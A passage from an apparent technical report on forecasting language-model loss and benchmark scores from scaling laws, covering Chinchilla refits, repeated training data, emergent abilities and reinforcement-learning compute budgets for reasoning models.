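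Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. The refit gives α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and brings the third method's estimate back to about 20 tokens per parameter. Another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), uses only the 217 points below 1e21 FLOP and gives α = 0.351 and β = 0.459.

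The table uses each set of constants to calculate how loss changes when training compute rises from 2.15e25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, to 16 and 28 times that amount. The losses are for a hypothetical model trained with Chinchilla's recipe and the best split of compute between model size and training data, so they are not estimates of GPT-4's own loss.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* |
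|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.199 |
| Cut in reducible loss, 16 to 28 times the compute | 35% to 40% | 39% to 45% | 42% to 48% |
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Loss at 2.15e25 FLOP | 1.82 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Loss after the step | 1.78 to 1.77 | 1.87 to 1.86 | 1.94 to 1.93 |
| Absolute fall in loss | 0.045 to 0.052 | 0.032 to 0.037 | 0.024 to 0.027 |

The percentage cut looks fairly stable, at between a third and a half. The absolute fall varies by a factor of two, and the constants that give the largest percentage cut give the smallest absolute fall, because their higher floor leaves less reducible loss. With the original constants, the run on 100,000 H100s ends with a loss below the first refit's floor. Nobody has measured the floor directly, so "40% of the reducible loss" is a share of a poorly known quantity.

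Predicting the cluster run's loss also means extending the curve to 110,000 to 200,000 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, which was 3e21 FLOP. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only large runs available to check the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their results, where the smallest models followed a different trend from the largest, but left it out of the formula.

A fall in loss of 0.02 to 0.05 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability 2% to 5% higher than before, in relative terms. Kaplan and colleagues warned against judging such seemingly trivial gains against the total loss. They suggested that the distance to the floor may matter more, and that a small reduction in loss could come with a large change in quality. They compared the smooth curve to economic growth, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Scaling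 experiments can't settle whether these gains are trivial or important, because they measure only the loss.

### The prediction of GPT-4's loss

The main public test of such a curve at the frontier comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with GPT-4's methods, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law in compute with a floor. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It reports that the prediction was highly accurate. (It also predicted a coding score.)

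A 10,000-fold increase in compute is much larger than a 16-fold or 28-fold one. If OpenAI could forecast loss across the larger increase, a developer that already has GPT-4's results and keeps the same training recipe should find the loss of a run on 100,000 H100s fairly easy to predict. Outsiders would have to use constants fitted to someone else's recipe.

This is still one success, reported by the company that made the prediction. OpenAI's text gives no figure for the prediction error, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't redo the fit. A developer whose prediction failed would have had little reason to publish it. OpenAI had spent much of the project making its training methods behave predictably at different sizes, because tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error was impractical. Predictions might be less accurate for models trained with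 less carefully prepared methods.

### How much text the run needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². Solving for N gives the size of the best model, and multiplying N by 20 gives the number of training tokens.

| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15e25 FLOP (GPT-4 estimate) | 0.42 trillion | 8.5 trillion |
| 3.4e26 FLOP (100,000 H100s, 16-bit) | 1.7 trillion | 34 trillion |
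| 6.0e26 FLOP (100,000 H100s, 8-bit) | 2.2 trillion | 45 trillion |

Training on the cluster would require about 24 to 32 times the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. The faulty constants, which imply 70 tokens per parameter, would have raised the requirement for the same two runs to 63 and 84 trillion tokens.

Many developers deliberately go beyond 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model a third of the best size, trained on three times the text, has a reducible loss only 8% higher. It costs about a third as much to run, which saves a lot of money for a company with millions of users. But training such a model on this cluster would take 100 trillion tokens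 or more.

Under the formula, a moderate shortage of text also reduces the benefit of a larger cluster only slightly, but a severe shortage removes more than half of it. Suppose a developer has only a third of the text that the 16-fold run needs, uses each token once, and puts the spare compute into a model three times as large. The reducible loss is again 8% higher than it could have been, and the gain over GPT-4's compute shrinks from 39% to 34%. With a tenth of the text and a model ten times as large, the gain shrinks to 17%.

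### Repeating text

A developer short of text can also train the model on the same text more than once. Each pass through the data is an epoch. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, and Hoffmann and colleagues kept nearly all their runs below one epoch.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. It replaces D in the formula with an effective number of tokens:

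effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra passes, and R* a fitted constant that controls how quickly repeated passes become less useful. If R* were 10 (an invented figure), four extra passes would add as much effective data as 3.3 passes of new text, and forty would add as much as 9.8. The effective data could never exceed 11 times the original, however many passes were made.

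Under this formula an extra pass can be useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, showed that it can do harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. With enough repetition the loss on new text began to rise, because the models were overfitting, or learning the quirks of particular documents at the expense of language in general. Larger models did so sooner. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and then adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

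penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. A more detailed version, in which each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before, fits better.

To see which formula gives the best advice, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each one recommended. This is what happened with 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP:

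| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The best and worst of these differ by 0.14 in loss, although they used the same text and compute. A run of this size would need 8.2 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, sixteen times what it had. When data is this scarce, how compute is divided has a large effect on loss.

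The 2023 work had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in its basic formula, which came from Hoffmann's runs. With those constants, the formula explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 work's own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants directly to the single-epoch runs, the formula explained 99% and the conflicting advice disappeared. The two experiments had even used the same source of text, though they differed in text preparation and training software. Using Chinchilla's constants to forecast a commercial model in 2026 is much harder to justify.

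Overfitting also depends on weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so discourages memorisation. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. The stronger setting made single-epoch runs slightly worse but improved results when compute was plentiful and training text was scarce. With 500 million tokens and 3e19 FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 18.2 to 16.6.

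Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, raise weight decay steeply as the model grows and as the number of epochs increases, and average the predictions of several models or of several saved copies of one model. Loss on a fixed dataset then keeps falling as compute increases, and the best way to use more compute is to increase both model size and epochs. Lovelace and colleagues recommend fewer epochs at high compute, but they hold weight decay fixed when they calculate the best combination of model size and epochs, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

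If either result holds for large models, a bigger cluster could still lower the loss despite a shortage of text. But the experiments are tiny. Lovelace and colleagues worked at around 1e19 FLOP, and a run on 100,000 H100s is more than ten million times larger. They acknowledge that they can't confirm their exponents at that scale. Vegesna and colleagues checked their rules for weight decay and learning rate at up to 16 times the compute used to fit them, and some of the fits they show use only 50 million tokens. They then extrapolate to 5 trillion tokens and 1e29 FLOP, where their law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's. Both results are interesting research, but they are a poor basis for predicting the next commercial model.

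A sparse model, or mixture of experts, sends each token through only a small part of the network, so it can have many more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic. For sparse models, the N in C = 6ND counts only the parameters active for each token, and the best ratio of tokens to active parameters may not be 20. At a ratio of 60, for example, the two cluster runs would need 58 and 77 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the advantage of sparse models shrank as the models grew, but note that those experiments held the amount of training text fixed and so may have underestimated the advantage. Lovelace and colleagues trained only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so their advice on size and repetition may not apply to sparse ones.

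## Predicting task scores from smaller models

A developer that can forecast the loss of a training run on 100,000 H100s still has to convert that loss into scores on particular tasks. The loss is an average over text that mostly has little to do with any one task, and a benchmark's scoring rules can turn gradual improvement into an abrupt jump in scores.

### How a smooth fall in loss becomes a jump in scores

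Many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. A program with one wrong line fails its tests, and a long calculation with one slip gives the wrong number. In an invented example, a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, mistakes at different steps are independent, and ten times the compute always halves the error rate per step. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes this task with probability p^20.

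| Relative compute | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task | Negative log of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% | 10.2 |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% | 0.5 |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would typically score 0 and 1. A researcher who had tested only those two would see almost no progress, but the next two models would score about 12 and 36. Accuracy per step followed the same rule throughout, so the jump comes entirely from how the tasks are scored.

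The last column, the negative natural logarithm of the success rate, roughly halves with each tenfold step, so a forecaster could extrapolate it easily. But it is hard to measure, because the smallest model succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts and an ordinary test would record no successes.

In this example, a 16-fold increase in compute raises a model's score from 1.2% to 16%, or from 60% to 80%, depending on where it starts. Small forecasting errors also grow. If a developer expects 90% accuracy per step and gets 92%, success on the whole task is 19% instead of 12%. In real tasks, a mistake at one step often matters less, because a model that checks its work can recover from it.

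Multiple-choice questions have only one step, but their scores are hard to predict for another reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed their training compute.

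On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1 reduced that share to 40%. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

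Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from smaller models because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer of a four-option question. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, so a model that assigns more probability to the right answer can still lose a point. For example, a larger model might raise the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40 and the most likely wrong one from 0.25 to 0.45. Its loss on the right answer would fall from 1.20 to 0.92, but it would get wrong a question that the smaller model got right.

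### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

The best-known forecast of a task score accompanied the forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

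where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem, C is training compute, and α and k come from the fit. The logarithm straightens out the slow start and sudden rise in the same way as the last column of the 20-step example.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It reports a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one it shows in a chart. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

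This is encouraging evidence for a developer, because a thousandfold extrapolation is far larger than the step to 100,000 H100s. But the method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model used in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast could not have included a coding ability that the small models lacked entirely.

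The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the percentage that companies advertise. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass rate is 50% and its average negative logarithm is 0.69. If it solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, its average pass rate is still 50%, but its average negative logarithm is 1.20. A developer could therefore predict one measure accurately and be wrong about the other. OpenAI gives no numerical error for the prediction, and the result is weakened, like its loss forecast, by the fact that the company chose what to publish.

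OpenAI also reports a trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect that would have misled anyone who extrapolated it. The model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, when the outcome suggests the opposite. For example, someone accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and wins. The right answer is that taking the bet was a mistake. The prompt includes solved examples whose answers are correct but encourage the model to judge by the outcome.

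According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models score about as well as random guessing on this task at first, then fall below that level at around 1e22 FLOP. GPT-4, with about 2,000 times that much compute, reversed the decline. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling. Those models were perhaps getting better at spotting the misleading pattern before they became good enough to ignore it.

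### Averages and individual tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, published a backtest with far more detail. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three bodies of text. To predict task scores they first fitted loss to compute and to the ratio of tokens to parameters, and then fitted average error on a set of tasks to loss:

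average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Under this formula, equal reductions in loss reduce error by increasing amounts. If γ were 2 (an invented value), each 0.1 fall in loss would produce a 22% larger improvement in the average score than the previous fall did. This partly offsets the smaller reduction in loss from each successive tenfold increase in compute.

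Gadre and colleagues chained the two fits together and predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. The smaller models used for the forecast took a twentieth of the large model's compute. Predicting loss alone took a 300th of the compute. To forecast task scores, they had to add a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit, which increased the compute for the small runs to about eleven times as much.

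Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46. They kept a task if at least one model of 154 million parameters beat random guessing by ten percentage points, so the average covered only tasks that small models had begun to learn. They acknowledge that scores on individual tasks are harder to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks individually. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved regularly enough to extrapolate with a simple formula. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low before suddenly improving.

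The 39% comes from one collection of fairly small models. It would probably be higher for larger ones, since a task too hard for every model in the sample will show no trend. Lourie and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared ten of the tasks with results from another project. That project's models covered too narrow a range of loss to show a trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the trend appeared over a wider range.

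Some differences had causes other than range. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The two projects used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve on a sentence-completion task when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages. When they measured it on code, one collection appeared much better than the other. A developer who changes the training data along with the cluster therefore can't assume that the old relation between loss and scores holds.

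The two results are compatible, because an average can be predictable even when many of its parts are not. Gadre and colleagues fitted their formula directly to the average score on the 17 tasks, and its forecast was accurate. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that shifts of probability between wrong options do not cancel out when a benchmark averages over questions, but the formula can still account for these shifts as long as their effect changes gradually with scale. A new kind of training data could disrupt that gradual change.

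More flexible methods can reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, instead of choosing a formula in advance. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Because the method needs earlier scores, it is more useful to a developer tracking its own models than to an outsider who knows only the size of a cluster.

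### Tasks that require a written solution

None of the 46 tasks required the model to write out a solution of its own, which is how people mostly use these systems. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts on problems that do. They used Pythia, a public family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Their measure was the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and they fitted

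−log(success within k attempts) = E + A/C^α

with separate constants for each k. The target was the largest model, trained with about 2.16e22 FLOP. They fitted the formula to all the models below some limit on compute, predicted the target, then raised the limit and repeated the exercise.

For one attempt or a hundred, the forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about a thirtieth. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

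Within the reliable range for one attempt or a hundred, the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the true success rate were 50%, the forecast would be between about 47% and 54%. If it were 2%, the forecast would be between 1.4% and 3.0%, a large relative error for someone who wants to know when a rare ability will become useful.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting success from the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. The constants in their formula stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute, although the forecasts were about as accurate as the others. This stability looks promising for longer extrapolations, but a forecaster would still have to predict the probability of the reference solution for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

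OpenAI's thousandfold forecast went well beyond these ranges. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different sizes and had removed the hardest problems, both of which should make scores easier to predict. The Pythia backtest covers one model family and one main benchmark, so its limit of two orders of magnitude may not hold generally. The step to 100,000 H100s is 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is within that limit.

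### Forecasts across different developers' models

Outsiders rarely have a series of small models trained with the same recipe as the one they want to predict, so the alternative is to pool published models from many developers. Owen (2024) did this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, relating the models' benchmark scores to their training compute. The weakness is that developers can get very different results from the same compute.

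Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict task scores from measures of ability instead of compute. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three weighted sums of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two gave more weight to reasoning and programming.

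Within a model family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The line differed between families because some developers turned compute into ability more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score on another task from the three measures.

They used 47 models with up to 8.4e22 FLOP to predict 30 stronger ones, the largest of which had 75 times as much compute. On four tasks, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, the ability measures gave much smaller errors than training compute did. (For the arithmetic tasks they lowered the limit to a quarter, because many of the smaller models had nearly perfect scores already.)

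Researchers can choose a method that happens to suit the data they have, so Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the models for a second test existed. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves for the four tasks predicted their scores accurately. The forecasts for school mathematics were somewhat off when the models answered without written reasoning, but still better than forecasts from compute. The method also used much weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many rounds of action. That evidence is more limited because each benchmark had only one or two held-out systems.

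In one comparison, compute predicted the average score across the many tasks of BIG-Bench Hard reasonably well. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging removes much of the noise in individual tasks, which fits the results of Gadre and colleagues. Even on this average, compute gave poor predictions for the Phi models, which Microsoft trained on synthetic text.

The ability measures come from the new model's own benchmark scores, which a forecast from cluster size can't use. Somebody has to train and test the model first, or predict those scores by another method. The approach is therefore useful for estimating how a model will do on an expensive or unfamiliar test, but it does not show that an outsider can predict a model's performance from the size of the cluster.

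Models trained by different developers with similar compute can score very differently, as data collected by Ruan and colleagues show. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, used about 3.9e23 FLOP and scored 31% on MMLU, while Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B used slightly less, 3.4e23, and scored 69%. A tenfold increase in compute within Meta's Llama 2 family, from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model, produced a smaller gain, from 44% to 70%. BLOOM was older than Qwen1.5-14B, so part of the gap between them reflects progress in methods, which an outsider would also have had to forecast.

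### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. If such abilities are common, small models' scores cannot be used to predict what a model trained on a larger cluster will be able to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps can come from how researchers measure performance. An all-or-nothing score hides progress on the individual steps, and a test with few samples records a small chance of success as zero. The 20-step example has both problems, and a score for each step would have shown steady improvement from the start.

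Ruan and colleagues add that earlier studies had too few models. With only five, spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a break. Using a larger collection of models, Ruan's team found smooth S-shaped curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply using only models that scored slightly better than chance. On another of the tasks, converting text into phonetic symbols, they predicted this point roughly but not the exact curve.

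Better measurement does not always make task scores predictable. In a later study of multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and colleagues found that a continuous measure, the Brier score, failed to restore predictability. It gives partial credit for probability on the right option, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Du and colleagues (2024) claim that task scores become predictable only after loss falls below some threshold. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some sudden improvements remained "stubbornly emergent".

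Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. The 2023 reply is a strong argument that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change inside the model, but a weaker argument that forecasters could have predicted the rise. They would have needed to choose the right finer measure in advance, and the small models would have needed to show measurable performance on it. The all-or-nothing score also matters to a customer who needs a whole program to work. For that customer, a rise from 1% to 36% is a real change, even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

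### What the backtests support for a 10- to 30-fold step

A developer that keeps the same training recipe and has a model of GPT-4's size can reasonably forecast its next model's average score on a set of familiar tasks. Gadre and colleagues made such a forecast across a 20-fold increase in compute. The developer can also forecast pass rates on problems that its present models sometimes solve, as OpenAI did across a much larger increase. A forecast for a single benchmark deserves less confidence unless the developer has seen scores on that benchmark improve regularly across its own models.

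Apart from OpenAI's, the tests within a single training recipe used much smaller models. The largest run that Gadre and colleagues predicted, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, used about 7.6e21 FLOP. That is less than 1/40,000 of what 100,000 H100s can supply in 100 days at 16 bits. The tasks were also easier than those developers now compete on. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier work had not tested these methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Good forecasts of average scores on simple multiple-choice tests are weak evidence that the methods can predict scores on tasks that take long chains of reasoning.

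The backtests give little support for forecasting an ability that no smaller model has shown. When the pass rate is zero, the ability could appear after another tenfold increase in compute, or it could need a thousandfold increase. A developer can sometimes forecast better by breaking the task into steps and measuring progress on each, but it must then know which steps matter and how errors combine.

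Forecasts of another developer's model from its compute are also poorly supported, even for familiar tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that post-training produces large differences between models with similar FLOP. Published scaling studies don't solve this problem. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 and found that most omitted details needed to reproduce the results. An outsider can use Ruan and colleagues' method once the new model's first benchmark scores are public, but the forecast then relies mainly on those scores, not on the size of the cluster.

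## Experiments on compute spent after pretraining

The forecasts of loss and task scores discussed so far assume that a larger cluster means a larger pretraining run. From late 2024, developers also used the chips to train finished base models by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check.

### How RL on checkable tasks works

The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes several attempts, each with long reasoning before the final answer. A program gives each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0. In a common version of the method, the training procedure then subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The procedure makes the tokens of the successful attempts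 more probable and those of the failures less probable.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs a base model that sometimes solves the problems, and needs harder problems as the model improves.

The method became a competing use for large clusters after September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the model o1. On AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved about a tenth. o1's score kept rising with more RL and longer reasoning per answer. RL had used very little compute until then, so developers could increase that compute many times over before it added much to the cost of a model.

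### OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3

OpenAI published charts of AIME scores against the logarithm of compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read these values off them (the o3 chart uses a different version of AIME):

| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | about 17 |
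| o1, inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | about 16 |

The data points lie close to straight lines, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* cautions that a straight line on a logarithmic axis means each equal gain requires exponentially more compute. At 17 points per tenfold increase, the second 17-point gain takes ten times as much compute as the first.

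Even a version of the o1 charts with numbers on the axes shows only relative amounts, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a step on the training chart cost a thousand dollars or a million. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* points out that the training and inference axes probably cover very different sums, because a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training a model but not on each answer. The training charts also don't show how long the answers were at each point, so some of the rise may come from longer reasoning.

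Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* concludes that the "training compute" axis on the chart of o1 and o3 scores probably shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining. If the axis shows only RL compute, o3 used ten times as much of it as o1. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes the same "more compute = better performance" trend in RL that the company had seen in pretraining.

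Besides reasoning for longer, a model can use more inference compute by answering each problem many times and submitting the most common answer. With 64 answers per problem, o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 83%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 64 answers per problem raised its score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. A forecaster who knows how much inference compute a model will use therefore also needs to know which benchmark the developer will report.

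### A controlled study of RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments with absolute numbers attached. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems, and tested them on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. To the results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

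R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted the results when the run was extended to 100,000 hours. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave performance ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

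This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the later part of an RL run from the earlier part. But the extrapolations cover only twofold and threefold increases in compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered at least a 10,000-fold increase. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs of the same type could supply the compute for the largest run in one hour.

The ceiling also depends heavily on method. In one set-up, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. Some methods that looked better at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Two developers with equal RL budgets could therefore end up with quite different models.

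In one of the comparisons, B was about 2. With that value, increasing compute from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid takes the model from 10% to 90% of its possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds less than ten percentage points. Once a model is near its ceiling, ten times the compute on the same problems may therefore add very little. A developer can raise the ceiling with a larger model, longer answers or larger batches. The larger Scout model, for example, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used.

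The forecasts concern problems of the kind the model trained on. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose steadily with compute, but in some runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. An RL curve can therefore be forecast correctly without showing how well the model will do on other kinds of problems.

### How much depends on the base model

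*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) notes that the results of RL depend on the base model and the problem set as well as on total compute. Shen, Li and colleagues studied the influence of pretraining in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They used chess because models small enough to train many times can still play it reasonably well. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

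Loss after pretraining predicted the score after RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. Models with more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Under the law that Shen and colleagues fitted, the best share of the compute budget for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget grew. The link between pretraining and later gains also held for a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained mainly on mathematical text.

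The experiment also bears on whether RL adds abilities or only draws out those learned in pretraining. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. For all but the smallest model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed barely rose. So RL did both here, though it seems to have mostly drawn out existing abilities.

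If that holds for commercial models, a larger pretraining run still helps when the developer plans a lot of RL. The 20% to 28% is a much less reliable guide. These runs used around 1e20 FLOP or less, under a millionth of what 100,000 H100s supply in 100 days. Chess puzzles also have one best move that a program can verify, while much useful work has no single best answer and can't be checked by a program.

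### Grok 4 and the size of RL budgets

In July 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It claimed to have used more than ten times as much compute as before and made its training six times as compute-efficient. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Grok 4 used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. A chart in the launch video, which Ord reproduces, suggests that xAI used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

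"Pretraining scale" could mean using as many GPUs, GPU-hours or FLOP as pretraining. These measures can differ a lot because generating an attempt token by token generally uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. For example, if utilisation during RL were a fifth of that in pretraining (a hypothetical figure), the same number of GPU-hours would provide a fifth of the FLOP. According to R&D World, xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival. Outsiders could hardly check this because the rivals kept their budgets secret.

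The public figures for other models vary enormously:

| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 1e20 FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 1e23 FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6e23 FLOP | about 20% |
| Grok 4 | undisclosed | about 100%, if the launch chart shows FLOP |

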